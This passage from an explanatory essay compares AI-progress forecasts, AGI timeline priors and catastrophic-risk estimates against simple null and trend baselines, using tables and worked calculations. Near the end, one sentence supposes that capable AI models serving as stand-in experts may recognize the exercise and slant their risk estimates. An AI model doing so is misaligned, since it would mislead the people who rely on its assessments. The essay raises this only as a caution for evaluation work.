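| Result achieved by AI systems | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
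| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four questions provide much less evidence than four independent questions would, because language models improved faster than people expected, which affected every row. The experts' higher numbers may also reflect a general expectation of change instead of better knowledge of AI. On climate technology, where progress was slow, the experts did worse. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

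Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual participants did not beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These medians did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule.

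The Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This makes the pooled result hard to apply to AI. A no-change rule would have predicted that AI systems would keep their 2022 test scores, so it may have done badly on the AI questions but well enough on the others to compensate. The Institute's summary doesn't give the rules' results by topic or report any comparison with a uniform distribution, a base rate or shuffled forecasts. Shuffling forecasts among questions with similar base rates would show whether the participants could tell which unlikely events were more likely than the rest.

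### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the starting value, median forecast and outcome for each survey question. It doesn't score a baseline, so the last column, calculated from these figures, compares the median forecast's error with the error of repeating the starting value.

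| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill score against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.74 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.96 |
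| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The forecasters beat the no-change prediction on everything that changed quickly, but did much worse than it on public opinion, which hardly changed. Predicting no change is a weak baseline for a benchmark on which AI systems are improving fast.

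The no-change baseline depends on which score is used as the last value. OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, raising the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The forecasters' skill score on that question is +0.23 with 71.7% as the last value and +0.73 with 55%. Recorded outcomes can also be corrected later. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

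A trend baseline would be a harder test, but for benchmark scores it can't be a straight line. Scores on OSWorld rose 48 points in 2025 to 72.6%, and another 48 would take them to 121%. Evaluators usually extend the trend in log-odds instead, the logarithm of the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. The same gain in log-odds would take OSWorld scores to about 96% in another year. An evaluator should choose between such rules before seeing the results, because a rule picked afterwards can be chosen to match almost any outcome.

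For revenue, many respondents said they were extending growth of two to three times a year. The companies reached $30.4 billion, well above the median forecast of $16 billion. Tripling the survey's starting figure gives $14.1 billion, slightly worse than the median forecast. However, the survey had used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Tripling the true end-of-year total of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is better than the median forecast but still far too low. Most of the advantage therefore comes from having a newer figure.

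Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.258. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to measure skill. A no-change forecast would have given each rise a probability of 0 and scored 1, the worst possible.

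### Early results from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new AI forecasts every month since the summer of 2025. Many of its questions have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2040, but some already have partial answers.

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. That score reached the 2030 forecast about five years early, and it means the best score by the end of 2026 can't be below 33%.

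According to a reader's comment on the report, the best models had each solved one of the 15 problems when LEAP asked the question, which makes 6.7% the no-change forecast. If the final answer is 33%, the experts' error is 19 points and the no-change error is 26, giving the experts a skill score of +0.28. A higher final answer would lower the skill score, because the two errors would then be closer in relative size. Each problem is worth almost seven points. The same reader pointed out that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five were a smaller advance than it appears from the scores.

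Results that arrive before the deadline bias estimates of the panel's accuracy. The best score so far can only go up, so an early result can prove that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. If progress had stalled at 10%, nobody could know that the experts' forecast of 14% was too high until the end of 2026. Backtests that keep only resolved questions have a similar problem. A fair comparison scores all forecasts with the same deadline together, after that deadline has passed.

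### A backtest on METR's task horizons

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they are well suited to comparing a no-change forecast with a trend.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Suppose a forecaster had to predict the horizon of the leading model nine months later, in November 2025. A no-change rule predicts 60 minutes. Over 2019–2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, taken here as 207 days. The gap between the two releases is 273 days, so the trend rule predicts

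60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, measured 320 minutes. Errors in a quantity that doubles are easiest to compare in doublings:

| Rule | Prediction | Error in minutes | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 260 | log₂(320/60) = 2.4 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 150 | 170 | log₂(320/150) = 1.1 |

The trend rule's error was 55% smaller than the no-change rule's when measured in doublings, but only 35% smaller when measured in minutes. Both rules' predictions were too low. A doubling time of 113 days would have given an exactly correct forecast, but that figure could only be calculated once the result was known.

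This is a single comparison, and a model released a month earlier or later could have changed the result. METR had also changed its set of tasks by the time it published these values, so a forecaster in February 2025 might have started from a different number. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5 to 256 minutes and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet unchanged, the errors would be 2.1 and 0.8 doublings, and the ranking of the two rules would stay the same. A fuller backtest would repeat the calculation for every leading model, using only the data available at each release, and would account for the dependence between overlapping periods.

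In April and May 2026, LEAP's panel forecast the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year at 80% reliability, a stricter version of the measure. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The slow trend rule, doubling every 207 days from the start of the survey, gives 3.5 hours, and doubling every four months would have given 6.4. The panel's median forecasts on this question are almost the same as the slow rule's, so scoring them can't show much skill beyond it.

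On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is already twice the no-change forecast, but the other forecasts can't be scored until the year ends.

The panel's longer-range forecasts are further from the trend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, while the 207-day rule reaches eight hours in September 2027. The horizon would have to double only about every three years to go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and comparing their forecast with the trend rule would test those reasons.

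### Laplace's rule for arrival dates

Forecasters can't fit a trend line to a question about when something will first happen, because they have no series of measurements, only a number of years in which it hasn't happened. The simplest baseline assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening each year and estimates that chance with Laplace's rule of succession. Grilo applied this rule to Metaculus's questions.

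After *n* years without the event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 they will have worked for 70 years, presumably without producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. The chance of AGI in the following year is then 1/72. The chance of going ten more years without it is

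71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because every number except the first and the last cancels. The chance that AGI arrives within those ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. A fixed chance of 1/72 every year would give 13%. The rule gives slightly less because it lowers its estimate after each year of failure.

After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). This reaches 50% when *m* = *n* + 1, so the median remaining wait is about as long as the wait so far. For AGI, the chance reaches 50% in 2097.

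For the tournament's Mathematical Olympiad question, the rule would have given a baseline in late 2022, after 66 years of AI research, of 3/70, or 4.3%, for success within three years. Superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%. Starting the count in 2000 raises the baseline to 3/26, or 12%, which scores better than both groups because the event happened. One such event can't show which forecast was better, since a forecast of 100% would have scored best, but the two baselines show how much the rule depends on the starting year.

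### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, begins by applying Laplace's rule to the years without AGI and then criticizes this approach. Counting from 1956 to 2020, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but starting in 1800 gave 7% and starting in 2000 gave 43%. The length of a trial looks just as arbitrary as the start date. At the Dartmouth workshop, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials.

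Davidson traces these problems to one assumption. Before any research has taken place, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. He replaces the 50% with a lower figure, the first-trial probability. The general formula for the chance of success in the next *m* years becomes

*m* / (*h* + *n* + *m*)

where *h* is the number of years within which, at the outset, success was as likely as not. (This version assumes that the forecaster learns from failure at the same rate as under Laplace's rule, which Davidson considers reasonable for AGI.) Laplace's rule sets *h* at one year. A first-trial probability of 1/300 sets it at 299 years.

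With this formula, the unit of time no longer affects the forecast. Suppose someone judges that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of research, which makes *h* 180 years. The chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, is then 16/(180 + 64 + 16) = 6.2%. Counting in months multiplies every number in the fraction by 12, so the answer is still 6.2%.

A lower first-trial probability also makes the starting year less important. If people expected AGI to take centuries, a few decades of failure would barely change their forecast. Davidson also considered starting in 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and in 1650, when philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 as of 2020.

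| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1945 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 43% | 20% | 17% | 4.1% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Someone could still argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would lower the 1/300 row to 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights the years accordingly, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate returns to about 3%.

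Davidson's reply largely answers the objection about starting years and units of time, but the difficulty is now in choosing the first-trial probability. He estimates it from comparable cases. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also considers how often technologies have transformed work and society, and the rate at which mathematicians settle notable conjectures, about 1 in 170 per year. From these he chooses 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, though he calls all the arguments fairly weak. His method falls between a null baseline and a forecast, because anyone can apply the formula but choosing the comparable cases takes judgement.

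Defining trials by something other than time changes the estimate more. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial and, separately, each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so many trials would take place by 2036, and his central estimate rises from 4% to 8% using researchers' work and to 15% using computing power. He combines the three approaches, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036. Other plausible choices give estimates from 1% to 18%.

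Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's method with diagrams. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong calls the method useless, because a "first trial" at building AGI isn't a definite thing and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson's defence is that nobody has to believe in the trials. They are a way of producing a probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take, and the formula above can be read that way, with *h* as the median. The commenter's objection still applies to the choice of *h*, which no data can settle.

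An updated version of the calculation can be compared with the forecasts of LEAP's experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The two baselines assume that 2026 ends without AGI.

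| AGI by the end of | LEAP's median expert | Laplace's rule from 1956 | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 2050 | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 2065 | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| 2099 | 80% | 51% | 17% |

The experts' forecasts are above both baselines at every date, so the experts are relying on evidence beyond the number of years that have passed. Both baselines ignore how capable AI systems have become. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term numbers too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. It also means the baselines can't respond to rapid progress. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI within ten years fell from 13.3% in 2020 to 12.3% in 2026, because the only change in the rule's input was six more years without AGI.

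AGI can arrive only once, so its date will never provide enough data to score these rules. An evaluator could apply the same formula to many technologies that researchers were pursuing at some past date, and compare the predicted number of arrivals with the actual number. Davidson uses a rough version of this check to limit his estimate. He assumes that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade, which keeps the first-trial probability below 1/100.

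## Risk estimates for events that have not happened

Nobody can properly score an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that never happens. A forecaster who puts the yearly chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 1% both expect no catastrophe in a given year, and both will nearly always be right.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if an AI system could match a top-performing team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

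### What a quiet decade would show

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3%, another puts it at 1.5%, and ten years pass without such an epidemic. The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, and the second gave it 0.985¹⁰, or 86%. The ten years therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of

0.970 / 0.860 = 1.13

Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible would be 53% confident in the lower one after a decade without an epidemic. It would take about 190 years without one for the evidence to favour the lower figure by a factor of ten. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by a factor of about five, but the estimate is meant to help prevent epidemics.

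A null baseline can't settle the matter either. After 80 years, Laplace's rule gives a yearly chance of 1/82, or 1.2%, if no such epidemic has occurred, and 2/82, or 2.4%, if one has. The count is disputed, because some scientists attribute the 1977 influenza pandemic or COVID-19 to research accidents. Both results are well above the experts' 0.3%, but Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule applies here too. His more general formula gives 0.3% if one assumes at the outset that such an epidemic would take about 250 years to become as likely as not.

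An evaluator can check at once whether a forecaster's numbers fit together. If she gives the AI capability a probability of *q*, and the risk without it is *r*, her overall estimate should be

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can't be more than 20%. If *r* is 0.2%, *q* is about 8%. Each person's forecasts have to satisfy this equation, but group medians don't.

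According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. That makes the 1.5% estimate more relevant than the 0.3% estimate. It doesn't show whether the 1.5% is accurate, because someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about its effect on epidemics.

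### The case against using such estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their premise is that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or her own record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

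Forecasters have compared AI risk to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is similar enough to show how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that every choice of comparison takes judgement and that AI differs only in degree. Their critics use this concession to argue that nuclear escalation also lacks a clear set of comparable cases, yet governments still have to plan for it, so a poor comparison may justify a wide range instead of no estimate.

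Researchers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't cover whether people would lose control of it.

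The remaining way to estimate such risks is by judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's chart. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

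Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record may be less useful than usual for choosing between such estimates, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI and scores hardly penalize people who overestimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts by log score and about a trillion by Brier score.

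Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both predict the same events, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 shared events are then enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of them need to be rare. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and that outcome is about 20 times as likely under the true figure as under the 1% estimate.

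The main obstacle is therefore the lack of similar past cases, rather than the scoring rule. An evaluator would need hundreds of resolved, independent questions that resemble extinction from AI closely enough for skill on them to carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting, and the log score's infinite penalty for a wrong 0% may push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker because the best answer under the log score is the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say 0.505%, which is nearer the top of her range as a ratio but is also how likely she thinks the event is.

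Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that nobody can be confident of that if the risk can't be estimated, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so much of the dispute is about who has to justify what, and better forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

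Another reader objected that it is unclear what "no intervention" would mean in an estimate of AI risk. An asteroid forecast can assume that nobody intervenes, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Williams and colleagues partly avoid this problem by naming the safeguards. Their median expert gave a yearly risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

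### Testing estimators on questions with known answers

If nobody can check an estimate, an evaluator can ask the same people or system about similar quantities that are already known. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) did this for panels of language models in *Scalable Delphi*. In the Delphi method, experts independently give estimates and reasons, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Lorenz and Fritz have a language model play every expert, each with a different professional role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer.

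Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks. In BountyBench, AI agents must find, exploit and repair flaws in real software. Cybench uses tasks from hacking contests, and in CyberGym agents must produce working demonstrations of known flaws. The researchers hid one agent's success rate, showed a panel the other agents' rates, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. Five panelists each answered once, without the discussion round, and the mean of their answers was the panel's estimate. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

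| Benchmark | Agents | Mean of the other agents | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10, on three types of task | 12.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 20 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The panels removed between 50% and 78% of the baseline's error. But the baseline, the mean of the other agents' scores, is easy to beat because it ignores that newer models usually do better. Cybench's list includes nine Claude models, seven of which have both an older and a newer Claude on the list. Estimating each of those seven by averaging the scores of the Claude releases just before and after it gives an error of 4.7 or 5.5 points, depending on the order chosen for two models released on the same day. The mean of the other 19 agents is off by 19.7 points. The comparison with the panels is rough, since their errors on those seven models may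 differ from their overall errors, and a rule chosen after seeing the data has an unfair advantage. Still, much of the panels' skill on Cybench may consist of putting models in order of release and interpolating.

Memorized scores don't seem to explain the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to recall Cybench scores without any other information, the errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points. On agents whose results came out after each model's training data ended, the panels' errors rose only to 5.3 and 6.7 points, although these subsets contained just 11 and 8 agents. It is harder to rule out leaks from the agent descriptions that accompany the Cybench data, because some of them hint at the result. The description of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 7.5% of the tasks, mentions its "lower success". A panel that saw such a description of the hidden agent had a clue that the baseline lacked.

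### Why the null correlation is below zero

Lorenz and Fritz also withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels saw only numbers. The table shows the correlation between the estimates and the real success rates within each type of task.

| Benchmark | Names withheld | Names and descriptions given |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

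The negative numbers seem to suggest that the panels knew something and got it backwards. In fact, an uninformed panel should have a negative correlation in this test. If *n* agents have success rates that add up to *S*, the mean of the others for an agent with rate *x* is

(*S* − *x*) / (*n* − 1)

The mean of the remaining rates is lower when the hidden rate is higher. On Cybench, the baseline predicts 24.7% for the best agent, which scored 93%, and 29.3% for the worst, which scored 5%. The predictions fall in a straight line as the true rates rise, so their correlation is exactly −1, although they contain no information about any particular agent.

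A panel that guesses near the mean of the others will have a weaker negative correlation, because its guesses vary at random. Random variation around that mean with a standard deviation of 5.7 points on Cybench would give a correlation of about −0.22, and a standard deviation of 2 points on CyberGym would give about −0.40. The panels' results without names therefore match what guessing would produce.

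To find the null value for this correlation, the evaluator has to shuffle the success rates and then have the panel estimate each hidden rate again, as with any system that learns from the outcomes. Shuffling the finished estimates among the agents would give a null value of zero, which is wrong. Withholding the names takes less work and approximates the correct method. The correlation in BountyBench is positive even without names because the panel can still see how the same agent did on the other two types of task.

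The same effect explains the negative correlation in a second baseline for BountyBench. Lorenz and Fritz predicted each of an agent's scores by averaging its other two, and found a correlation of −0.42, which they call uninformative. Agents rarely find flaws but often repair them. Claude Code, for example, scored 5% on finding flaws, 57.5% on exploiting them and 87.5% on repairing them, so this baseline predicts 73% for finding and 31% for repairing. The negative correlation comes from mixing easy and hard types of task, so it doesn't show that an agent's other scores are useless for prediction.

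Pooling task types can also make a forecaster look more skilled than it is, as pooling did in Hamill and Juras's example of two islands. The GPT-5.1 panel's correlation across all of BountyBench was 0.97, but predicting the average for each type of task gave 0.79.

### Agreement between panels

For risks with no known answer, Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts. They repeated a study in which experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from language models at five levels of ability. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of one of them, and the Opus panel was within 12.8.

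A permutation test that shuffles one panel's estimates among the scenarios can show whether two panels agree about which scenarios are riskier. Five scenarios can be ordered in 120 ways, so if both panels rank them identically, the p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. If the rankings differ only in swapping two neighbouring scenarios, five of the 120 orders match the other panel's ranking at least as closely, and the p-value is 0.042.

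For the malware study, though, even 0.008 would mean little, because anyone who assumes that attackers benefit more from better AI will put the five levels in the same order. A more informative test would shuffle estimates among different attacks at the same level of AI ability, where this assumption would not help.

Giving experts the same starting figures also creates agreement. In a second study, on ransomware, the experts received estimates of the risk without AI and adjusted them. The table shows their median answers for the highest level of AI ability.

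| Quantity | Figure supplied | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

A no-change rule that repeats the supplied figures differs from the human experts' estimates by factors of 3 and 2. The Opus panel does worse than this rule, differing by factors of 5.8 and 2.25, while the GPT-5.1 panel clearly does better. Before shuffling estimates like these, an evaluator should divide each one by its supplied figure. Otherwise two panels would appear to agree merely because both were given the same starting figures of 200 attempts and 10 attackers.

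Even close agreement between estimates doesn't show that they are accurate. The ransomware study also collected estimates of ransom size. According to its information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. At the lowest level of AI ability, the human experts' median was $550,000, while the GPT-5.1 and Opus panels gave $180,000 and $175,000. The AI panels agreed within 3%, but most of their members had multiplied the payment by 30% and so answered a different question. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, both panels gave $575,000.

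Discussion had made the Opus panel worse. One of its five members had read the original question correctly and answered $575,000. After learning that this was far above the other members' estimates, it lowered its own to $275,000.

Adding more panelists helps little if they make the same mistakes. If *k* estimates each have an error variance of *v*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

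*v* × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

When estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging five of them removes only 16% of the variance. In the ransomware study, panelists running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after, while the same character running on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five characters run on one model therefore provide much less information than five independent experts, and a permutation test should keep them together as a block.

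### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring, in which the organizer randomly divides excellent forecasters into teams and scores each team on how closely it predicts another team's median forecast. The teams can get feedback within days, even on a question about the next 25 years.

The method is supposed to encourage honesty because a team that expects the others to look carefully for the truth can best predict their answer by doing the same. But if all the teams write 1%, they will also predict one another perfectly, and no team can gain by changing its answer alone. Karger and colleagues therefore propose ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They call the scores imperfect proxies that should be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias, or help to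 predict outcomes that people can check. Researchers can test this by asking for both kinds of forecast on every question and comparing them once the answer is known.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this method works for extinction from AI. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little evidence to find. It also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another, but the persuasion tournament's medians are now public, so anyone can copy them.

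This suggests using the last published median as a baseline, which amounts to a persistence forecast of opinion. A team that can't beat it has shown no skill beyond looking up a number. Beating it shows that a team understands other forecasters, but not necessarily that it understands the risk. For example, two teams that both say 3% get perfect reciprocal scores even if the true risk is 0.03%.

### Planting false estimates

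Another way to test a review process is to plant errors and see whether the reviewers find them. SaferAI, a non-profit that models AI risk, tried this on one cybersecurity expert and reported the test in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave him 12 probabilities for the steps of a ransomware attack without AI assistance, having replaced three of them and rewritten the reasons given for those three. They warned him that some values might be false, but did not say which or how many.

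| Step of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the attacker |

He objected to all three in the right direction, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. The strength of this evidence depends on how he reacted to the other nine estimates, which they don't report. If he had objected to exactly three of the 12 at random, the chance of picking the right three would have been 1 in 220. If he had objected to six at random, the chance of including all three would have been 20 in 220, or 9%. If he objected to all 12, finding the false ones took no skill. As with Finley's tornado forecasts,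 judging his objections requires a count of false alarms as well as hits.

He was also only one reviewer, he knew to look for errors, and the changes were large, from 20 to 65 percentage points. His mild reaction to the 90% for administrator rights suggests he might have accepted a smaller change. A stronger test would use many reviewers, alter a different random selection of estimates for each one, by varying amounts, and count objections to altered and unaltered estimates alike. Even that test would only measure whether reviewers notice changes to SaferAI's estimates. If the reviewers share a mistaken belief with SaferAI, the reviewers will approve the original numbers and reject better ones.

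### Validating a risk model in parts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build and test models of AI risk. The participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Backtests on smaller cyberattacks are also difficult, because sources disagree about the damage and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, researchers will lose the AI-free attacks they need for comparison.

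The workshop paper suggests checking a model's internal behaviour instead. Researchers can vary one input at a time to see which matter, and check whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't guarantee accuracy. Stability alone is not evidence of skill, because a model that returned 1% whatever its inputs would also seem perfectly stable.

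Varying one input at a time can also miss errors in how a model combines its inputs. Most current risk models assume that the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently. For an attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, this assumption gives an overall chance of about 3%. If the same AI capability decides all five steps, the chance is 50%. The workshop paper notes that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so the true figure may be well above 3%.

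Comparing several risk models might help. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can be useful even when they disagree about total damage, if they rank possible safeguards in the same order. Shuffling the rankings can test whether the models agree more than they would by chance, though agreement may again reflect shared assumptions. This caution applies especially when language models stand in for experts, because AI systems are then estimating the risks of AI systems, and more capable ones may recognize the exercise and slant their answers.

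Controlled trials offer better evidence, because they can measure a single step. The workshop paper suggests comparing a risk model's estimates with trials of how much AI improves people's ability to do a dangerous task. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial of this kind, which measured whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts. The null baseline for both groups' forecasts is a prediction that AI makes no difference.

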